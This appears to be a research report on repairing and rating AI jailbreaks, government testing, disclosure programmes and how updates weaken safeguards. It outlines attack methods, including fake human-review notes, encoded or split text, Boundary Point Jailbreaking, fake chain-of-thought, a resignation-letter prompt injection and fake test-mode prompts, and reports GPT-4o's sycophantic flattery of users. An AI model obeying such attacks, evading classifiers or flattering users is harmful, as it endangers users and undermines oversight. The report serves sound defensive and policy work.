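Anthropic made both kinds of repair after tests by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how government testers got past early classifiers by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched that weakness. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers could not detect them. Anthropic responded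 by restructuring its safeguards against the whole class of attack, but did not specify the new structure. The testers had also found attacks that split harmful text into innocent-looking pieces, a problem that the exchange classifier later addressed.

Patches are quicker than redesigns and have more predictable effects. They make sense for an isolated mistake, or as a temporary measure while engineers work on something better. A redesign may at first cost more, as the exchange classifier did, but it can also stop attacks that no one has reported. The distinction is not always sharp. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) says that many of the jailbreaks the company knows about exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for one may also stop others.

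To find classes of attack, testers need more access than ordinary users have. Anthropic gave the institutes unreleased classifiers, versions of its models with and without safeguards, internal documentation and the classifiers' scores. The testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against increasingly strong safeguards. They also built software that repeatedly changed a weak jailbreak until it became an effective universal one.

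Retraining a classifier is sometimes the wrong repair. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) says that the UK institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports about OpenAI's biological safeguards. OpenAI trained its classifiers on some of the attacks. It responded to other reports by changing the product's software or how it enforced its policies. Some flaws were configuration errors that let harmful material enter or leave the system without passing through moderation, which a better classifier would not have fixed.

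The two teams met about once a week from May to August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. Towards the end, finding a universal jailbreak required sophisticated methods and set off many warnings. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers, but an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing. According to OpenAI, the institute concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

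### Automated attack and retraining at OpenAI

OpenAI has automated more of the cycle for Atlas, a web browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and carry out tasks for the user. The main danger is prompt injection, which can make the agent act against the user's interests.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that the company trained to find such attacks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. The attacking model sends a proposed injection to a simulator, which returns a record of how the browser agent would react. The attacking model then revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary. The record includes the agent's reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to outsiders, so the company's model has an advantage over real attackers.

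OpenAI found an attack in which a malicious email told the Atlas agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent to ignore such instructions, focusing on the attacks that still worked, and released it to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the agent, since records of successful attacks can reveal weaknesses in monitoring or in the agent's standing instructions.

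OpenAI said that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported that outside experts shared this doubt and saw the risk as "a feature not a bug".

By July 2026, OpenAI had moved this work into the training of its main models. *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model trained alongside a group of defending models. OpenAI rewarded the attacker for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them while still completing their tasks, so each side had to improve as the other did. In a test on GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

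OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. On the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best product model from four months earlier. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered a class of attack called "fake chain-of-thought" (a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before answering). This attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also checked whether the model had become safer merely by refusing more requests or losing abilities, and found that it had not.

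GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure probably overstates its general robustness, because GPT-Red also supplied Sol's training examples. The result for fake chain-of-thought attacks is better evidence of how well training fixes a known weakness. Over several model releases, training made these attacks much less effective but did not eliminate them.

### How retraining can break things

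Retraining changes a classifier's judgments in ways that its developers cannot fully predict. Swanda and colleagues warn that a new version may block inputs that the old one allowed, even if the company intended only to stop a new attack. Customers' software that depends on those inputs will then stop working. Security companies have already disrupted important systems with updates that produced too many false positives.

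A company cannot judge an update by its catch rate alone, because attacks are rare and even a small increase in the false positive rate can block many more harmless requests. Suppose that a product receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. If retraining raises the number of attacks stopped from 90 to 95 but also raises the false positive rate from 0.05% to 0.10%, the company stops five more attacks and blocks about 500 more harmless requests.

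The same problem affects the test data. If people or software wrongly label 1% of harmless examples as attacks, the company cannot use those labels to verify a false positive rate of 0.05%. Cisco therefore combines labels from several language models, human reviewers and other sources, and has people check the doubtful cases.

Cisco never overwrites a working version of its safeguards. Engineers install the new version beside the old one and run both on a large collection of stored prompts. Analysts examine where the results differ and correct systematic errors, sometimes by adding a rule. The new version then runs in "shadow mode", scoring traffic without blocking anything. If the false positives, missed attacks and total number of blocked requests look acceptable, Cisco gradually moves customers to the new version and keeps the old one ready in case it has to switch back. A model update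 takes several days to weeks. Rules go through a shorter process because their effects are easier to predict.

Anthropic ran its next-generation classifiers in shadow mode on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, which is how Cunningham and colleagues obtained the refusal rate of 0.05%. But a shadow test cannot show how attackers will adapt, because they receive no refusals from the new version to learn from. Before it deploys a significant change, Anthropic also runs a dedicated bug bounty, in which it pays outsiders to find jailbreaks.

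Testing a new protection carefully leaves customers exposed to the original attack for longer. Quick rules reduce this delay for attacks with recognisable wording, but the reconstruction and obfuscation attacks on Anthropic's classifiers had no fixed wording to match.

### How long repairs take

Published repair times are few and hard to compare. The fastest well-documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for the user. In July 2025, CAISI combined two conventional software flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. Under certain conditions, this could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could access and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving the report. This is weak evidence about how quickly a company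 can repair a jailbreak, because part of the attack relied on ordinary software errors, which engineers can often correct without retraining anything.

Anthropic's evidence is less favourable. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* says that jailbreaks found privately, through its bug bounty and outside red teaming, "took longer to remediate than we had hoped". Anthropic had repaired all but the most recent one, which it was still working on, but it did not say how long the repairs took. It promised to improve and to return to the subject in its next report.

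The delay may have done little harm. Anthropic said it knew of no universal jailbreak that had become public since it introduced its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. In its earlier safety case, it had expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available for at most one day in every five to ten. The record up to February 2026 was better than that, but it did not show that Anthropic could repair such a jailbreak quickly, because none had appeared.

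Anthropic once presented offline monitoring as a way to find jailbreaks already in use, but by February 2026 it had found the results too difficult to act on and had given the work lower priority. Its searches of forums and black markets had turned up no universal jailbreaks, though it acknowledged that it might have looked in the wrong places. Rapid response can begin only when a company learns of an attack, so the weakness behind a jailbreak that a criminal keeps private may go unfixed until a paid tester happens to find it.

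## How does a company decide how urgent a reported jailbreak is?

When someone reports a jailbreak, the company has to decide how quickly to act and how much disruption to accept. A rushed fix may block legitimate work, and taking the model offline affects every customer, but waiting gives attackers more time. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the model was unavailable to the public for more than two weeks.

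### The Claude Fable 5 case

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the software flaws that attackers use to break into systems. Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using the same abilities. In the month before the release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

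Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. US officials heard about the report, and on June 12 the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

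The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) while Fable 5 was still offline. According to the analysis, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. It was the first time the United States had used export controls to restrict an AI model.

On June 26, the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day with a new classifier that Anthropic had trained to recognise the behaviour described in Amazon's report. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request, the system tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

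Anthropic says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need. This is good evidence that the company fixed the weakness Amazon found, but much weaker evidence of how well the classifier handles new attacks, because Anthropic built it to stop this one. Anthropic also admits that the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure for the increase.

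### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic argued mainly that the jailbreak gave people nothing they could not get elsewhere. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic concluded that the technique had allowed only routine defensive work.

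A fair comparison would be strong evidence that the answers in Amazon's report were not dangerous. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and did not explain how it ran the tests. Those details matter because a model can find a flaw much more easily if someone has told it which part of a program to examine.

The exploit code is also harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities. In the more detailed rules it published after the relaunch, Anthropic says it intends Fable 5's classifiers to block exploit development because of its high potential for harm. By that standard, the safeguards had failed, even if the failure helped nobody.

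The government's concern is easier to understand given what officials could have known on June 12. They described the source of the report as a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic said it had received only "verbal evidence" of a potential narrow jailbreak. Tests on weaker models can show how dangerous a particular answer is, but testers have to try a technique on many other tasks to learn what else it might extract, and the model had been public for only three days. If the technique had worked broadly, anyone who learned it could have had hacking abilities close to those of Mythos 5 while the testing went on.

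The shutdown also harmed security, because it took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws. Anthropic reports that researchers at CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, later examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. This suggests the directive was out of proportion to the danger, though officials did not have that assessment when they issued it.

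Outside tests of Fable 5 gave mixed results. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's report on the model, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic nevertheless said on June 30 that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Both statements can be true if the institute's jailbreak worked on only a limited range of harmful tasks. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in the tests for its AI Security Leaderboard, which suggests that the government had restricted one of the hardest models to jailbreak. The restriction could still be reasonable, because a jailbreak of a more capable model can do more harm.

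CNAS expects more of these incidents, partly because of a method called Boundary Point Jailbreaking that the UK institute developed in February 2026. When a model refuses every harmful prompt, an attacker can't tell which attempts came close to working. To find out, the attacker using this method adds random distortions to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through. The share that gets through is a score, which the attacker tries to raise by changing the attack text. The attacker also reduces the distortion each round, so getting through depends more and more on the attack text. By the end, the prompts read normally and the jailbreak works on the whole batch, and often on other requests.

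### The safety margin and its cost to defenders

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers are less likely to mistake a harmful request for a harmless one. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier release.

Someone who gets past the classifier may obtain only an answer that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, which the company considers a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, is more serious, and a universal jailbreak is worse still. Anthropic considers all the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported up to June 30 to be minor. When a company widens its margin by blocking more harmless answers, people may report more jailbreaks even though the model is no more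 dangerous, so the number of reports is a poor measure of risk.

Cybersecurity makes the margin especially costly because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. Both look for vulnerabilities, for example. Anthropic divides requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software | Block all of it |
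| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block it until the company can better restrict access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, analysing malware, investigating an attack | Allow it, though the margin causes some false positives |

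Security professionals have good reason to object to this arrangement. Anthropic acknowledges that the high-risk activities are part of their daily work, and that a legitimate test differs from an attack in who is doing it and whether they have permission. A classifier that reads only the conversation often cannot determine either. Defenders regularly use even some of the prohibited techniques, such as ways of avoiding detection. CNAS describes the result as frustrating for users when the safeguards block work that should be permitted.

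Anthropic's view of vulnerability research strengthens the objection. The company agrees with security researchers and the US government, who have long held that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more than attackers. It blocks automatic exploit generation because attackers can sometimes turn a public vulnerability report or security update into an exploit. It also tries to stop Fable 5 from finding very complex flaws that normally only top experts could identify. A better model would help defenders most with these flaws, since other tools can already find the simpler ones.

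When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Opus 4.8 answers instead. This may be only a small loss for ordinary debugging, but for difficult security work it removes the reason for choosing Fable 5. Organisations in Project Glasswing can use Mythos 5, so this mostly hurts defenders outside the programme, such as independent researchers.

The right margin depends partly on how much harm a missed request could do and how much defensive work the company is willing to lose. Both are hard to measure. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) acknowledges that developers find it hard to set thresholds and design safeguards for advanced cyber risks, although every Forum member had named these risks a priority.

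A company can later narrow the margin of harmless content that its safeguards block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company changed the model's biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests than it did at launch. The classifier still blocks some content that is very likely harmless. For cybersecurity, better identity checks would probably help more than a slightly narrower margin, because they would give Anthropic information about users that the classifier lacks.

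### Anthropic's draft severity scale

During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had no shared way to describe how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its five levels are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it.

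A reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Weaker models or other available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work, or makes experts much faster, with severe consequences if misused |
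| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort turns a known technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

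Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponisation concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak that produces work that impresses a professional hacker, but takes an expert prompter days to reproduce, would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation. Capability gain is lower when the model's answers are unreliable. If a model suggests 50 possible flaws and only two are real, an attacker needs expertise to tell which.

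Capability gain matters most because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated informational, however broad, easy or well known it is. If Anthropic's tests on weaker models were accurate, the technique in Amazon's report would presumably get this rating.

Reviewers can raise the initial level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they cannot lower it. They can raise it if a single answer is dangerous enough to need a response, even if the jailbreak is narrow or unreliable. They can also raise it if the company has no quick repair, or if an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other unfixed weaknesses.

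This rule makes it harder for a company to play down an inconvenient result after scoring. It gives less protection during scoring, because the reviewer still has to judge each axis. A company that wanted a low rating could argue that other tools already offered the same capability, and a zero on that axis would be enough to make the overall rating low.

### Log4Shell at two different dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own programs on other people's servers. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, someone jailbreaks an AI model and gets it to find this flaw.

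In the versions of the example set in December 2021, no other tool or model can find Log4Shell, so the jailbreak's capability gain is high. If the technique finds only this one flaw, it scores zero for breadth, and the total may understate the danger. Reviewers could then raise the level because the answer reveals a critical flaw in software that organisations around the world use.

Anthropic then imagines the same jailbreak today. The model gives the same answer, but every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell. The capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The score has changed only because other tools have improved.

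A jailbreak's urgency rating can go out of date. It may fall as scanners and rival models improve. It can also rise suddenly if the technique leaks, because discoverability would go from the bottom of the scale to the top. A company that rates a jailbreak once and leaves it at the bottom of a list may miss the increase.

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools makes sense as a way to measure how much additional harm it could cause, because an urgent repair would achieve little if attackers could get the same answer elsewhere. But the comparison also makes one company's standards depend on everyone else's. If a rival releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of better-protected models become less serious on the scale, even though the total danger has increased. Each company could then cite the others as a reason to delay repairs.

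### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS proposes four axes for the government to use. Three roughly match Anthropic's: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the answers are, and how many people could obtain or reproduce it. The fourth, depth, distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one question from one that keeps working through a long conversation or an extended task in which the model acts by itself. Anthropic has no separate axis for depth. One would have helped describe the UK institute's jailbreak of Fable 5, which became more worrying when the institute extended it from single exchanges to agent work.

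CNAS also matches responses to severity. The mildest response is to patch the jailbreak. More serious cases might require wider changes to the safeguards, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, an end to public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure computer systems that the jailbreak puts at risk. With these options, officials in June would have had intermediate steps to consider before an order that led to a complete shutdown.

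0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third scoring system, which rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and companies it affects. Its ratings can conflict with Anthropic's. If one technique made ten models reveal a flaw that every scanner can find, 0DIN would rate it higher because it affects ten models, while Anthropic would give it CJS-0. 0DIN's system is more useful for deciding how many companies to warn, and Anthropic's is more useful for deciding whether the answers themselves are an emergency.

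Both 0DIN and the Frontier Model Forum have modeled their jailbreak ratings on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported on November 10 that the Forum had proposed grading jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria correspond closely to three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. The Forum's members include OpenAI, so its involvement could bring in companies beyond Anthropic's partners.

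Experience with software flaws suggests that a severity score alone is not enough to decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* looks for lessons in two decades of CVSS severity scores and in two later systems, EPSS and SSVC. EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw soon, while SSVC uses a series of questions to recommend how quickly an organisation should act. EPSS and SSVC are useful because a severe flaw that nobody attacks can be less urgent than a moderate one that criminals are already using. Anthropic's scale accounts for some of this by including how easy a jailbreak is to weaponise and discover. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. For that class, the company promises to begin deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

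### How outsiders report a jailbreak

A company has to learn of a jailbreak before it can rate its urgency. Employees can contact the safety team directly, but outsiders need a bug bounty, a monitored inbox or a personal contact. After the Fable 5 case, Anthropic opened a programme for cyber jailbreaks on HackerOne, a platform where security researchers send reports to companies. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main submission channels around the clock.

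Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider this programme much better than the usual arrangements, even though it pays nothing. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may also report it to other affected companies, and can publish their findings once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Its main limitation is that it covers only cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened the programme because of outside pressure, since the company's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks remains much more restrictive.

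OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks in those fields, but a researcher has to be accepted and sign an NDA. Anthropic's agreement forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without permission, even ones the company has already fixed. It is also unclear whether participants may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Someone who is not accepted, or who refuses to sign, has no safe official way to report a jailbreak.

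If a researcher publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it, criminals can copy it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this and would let companies keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential. They object to permanent silence about a jailbreak's existence, which protects a company's reputation long after publication has stopped being dangerous. In ordinary software security, researchers traditionally waited a few months for a fix before publishing.

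Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (the company behind Grok) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated response.

Google argues that reporting programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because repairs require long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried these, they found no way to describe the method behind a jailbreak and received no confirmation that anyone had read the report. They also argue that repairs need not be slow, because some techniques can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. At least some repairs can be quick.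 In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic had a new classifier ready within three weeks of the model's release. If a repair will be slow, the company has more reason to learn of the problem early.

Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports. Legal scholars warned in 2024 that a developer's written record of a risk could later help someone prove the developer negligent. Such fear would explain some of the silence, but so would an understaffed safety team, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave do not claim to know which is responsible.

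### Who should judge the severity?

Even when a reporting channel is well run, the company still rates the severity of its own failures. Companies like to advertise how well their models withstand testing, so they have a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many leading developers before release. In its experience, companies listen but dispute how severe its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and do not guarantee any action.

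Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to check a decision. A researcher who disagreed with a decision could appeal to an independent specialist. The company could overrule the specialist only with approval from its leadership, and would have to include the overruling in published statistics. The company would still make the final decision, but it would be embarrassing for it to underrate jailbreaks regularly.

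For the longer term, they propose an independent clearing house. It would accept reports year-round, grade them, and notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited period for repairs, it would help researchers publish their work and pay them from a fund the companies support. It would also publish how long each repair took.

CNAS proposes giving much of this work to the US government instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test them on other companies' models and decide what the public could safely learn. They would also meet AI companies every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were gaining the advantage. Government testers could see classified intelligence about who might use a jailbreak, while an independent organisation might not have access to it. But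 officials would control publication, so researchers could face some of the secrecy they dislike in company programmes.

Either body would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so it would be an attractive target for spies and criminals. It would need strong security, and a company might hesitate to share details with it until a fix was ready.

Software security offers a precedent. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has received reports of vulnerabilities, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and arranged when to make the vulnerabilities public. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process. The tool is at an early stage, and AI companies can choose whether to take part.

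## What happens to safeguards when the model is updated or replaced?

Companies replace their models every few months and often update them in between, usually to make them more capable, cheaper or more pleasant to use. Any of these changes can undo earlier fixes to the refusals the model learned in training.

### How an update weakens safeguards

Training a model for one purpose changes the same internal numbers that produce the rest of its behaviour, so it can also change how the model behaves in other areas. Repeating the same training doesn't reproduce the same weaknesses, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates.

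OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly lost an important set of refusals this way. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes testing whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers use to detect dangerous orders. OpenAI switched off its biological classifiers for some of the test versions, which left only the model's own refusals. Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under these conditions, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous DNA sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, which SecureBio still considered risky because the user could apply the advice to the dangerous sequence.

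SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026. A week later OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on November 17. In the versions with all the product's safeguards, classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so ordinary users probably would not have noticed the problem. But the model would have refused almost nothing from anyone who got past the classifiers or was exempt from them.

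Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI also found "regressions in jailbreak resistance" in the update and then changed which high-risk requests both GPT-6.2 models refuse. He welcomes the admission but describes the problem as only partly mitigated.

A model can also become easier to misuse because it follows instructions better. Zang's *Your model upgrade just broke your agent's safety* describes a customer's AI agent whose resistance to prompt injection fell from 94% to 71% after it switched from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. OpenAI had trained GPT-4.1 to follow instructions more closely and literally, and the agent also followed instructions that attackers had hidden in the documents it retrieved. A classifier on the agent's output, tighter limits on its tools and a revised system prompt fixed the problem.

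Zang works for Promptfoo, which makes software for this kind of testing, and gives results for only one customer, so the size of the drop may not be typical. Better instruction-following also doesn't have to make a model more vulnerable. OpenAI's later training with GPT-Red made its models much more resistant to injections without making them worse at their tasks.

Classifiers can fall behind a more capable model. Suppose an attacker writes a harmful request in a cipher. The old model can't decode it and gives a useless answer, so it doesn't matter that the classifier can't decode it either. The new model can decode it, so the attack works. The classifier's old tests wouldn't reveal this gap, so testers have to send disguised requests through the new model and the classifier together. Less common languages can cause a similar problem, and Zang recommends testing attacks in several languages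 after every upgrade.

Customers can weaken a model's refusals themselves by fine-tuning it. In BadLlama, a 2024 experiment that Zang cites, researchers used standard fine-tuning to remove the safety training from Meta's small Llama 3 model in about five minutes, for less than $0.50. Anyone could download Llama 3, but companies that keep their models on their own servers can restrict the data that customers use for fine-tuning. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (2025) found that such restrictions were not enough to protect GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current fine-tuning services.

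Companies also compress models to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing their internal numbers less precisely. A compressed model can answer differently from the original, especially when a request is close to the line between what the model refuses and what it helps with. The company therefore needs to test both the original and the compressed version that people will use.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

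An update can make a model's ordinary behaviour harmful without any attacker, and the change can get through the company's review. In one of the best-documented failures of a model update, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, that was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

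OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company usually tests many small changes separately, then combines them in one updated model. The update it discusses included changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. One change rewarded the model during training according to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

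Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy under control. The new ratings probably made this worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

The combined model did well in most of OpenAI's tests. It generally scored well on fixed sets of questions about subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users who tried the new version with those of other users, and those who tried it seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working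 on related problems.

Experienced staff also talk to each new model before release, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against good measurements. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The A/B test was poor evidence about sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will give a flattering model good ratings.

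The release began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from users' reactions and its own monitoring that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

OpenAI then changed its rules for launches:

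- Problems with behaviour, including deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality, can block a launch, as other safety risks already could.
- Staff can block a launch on the basis of indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if the A/B test looks good.
- Sycophancy tests become part of the review, and testers' conversations with the model count for more in the final decision.
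- Some updates may first go to users who volunteer to try them and give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even subtle updates and explains their known limitations.

In a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the account to a good postmortem of a technical outage. In his view, OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the automated tests and the A/B test over the testers. The new rules address that mistake, but they don't specify how many testers have to be uneasy, or how uneasy they have to be, before OpenAI stops a launch. A company under pressure to release a model could still decide that the testers' concerns were too vague.

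### A jailbreak that worked on two generations

An update can leave an old weakness in place. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Using DeepSeek's own API, the team asked directly for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and the model refused every request. The team then tried three kinds of jailbreak.

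| Attack | How it works | Success rate | Attacker's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | Pretends that the model is in a developer's test mode without restrictions | 100% | About 15 minutes |
| Authority manipulation | Invents a user with special authorisation | 99.6% | About 45 minutes |
| Response prefill | Inserts a false safety assessment at the start of the model's reply, as if it had already approved the request | 99.6% | About 150 minutes |

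A public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 and shared on social media worked without changes on the next model, V4-Pro. Struppek and colleagues concluded that if DeepSeek had updated the model's safeguards at all, the update had not fixed this known weakness. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

GPT-6.2 Astra almost lost refusals that its predecessors had, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro inherited a weakness. Both can happen in the same update, because a developer may reuse training data that never covered an old jailbreak and also change the training that produced the old refusals. DeepSeek could have found the weakness by trying one publicly available prompt before release, though it may have done so and released the model anyway.

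The timing matters more for an open-weight model. DeepSeek can add classifiers to its own API, but it can't repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

### Are newer models safer?

Newer models are generally harder to jailbreak, though the improvement varies. *SoK* (2026) compared models released from 2023 to 2025 using several kinds of jailbreak. Recent models that reason before answering, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were much more resistant than earlier ones, but attacks that used several turns or combined methods still succeeded more than half the time.

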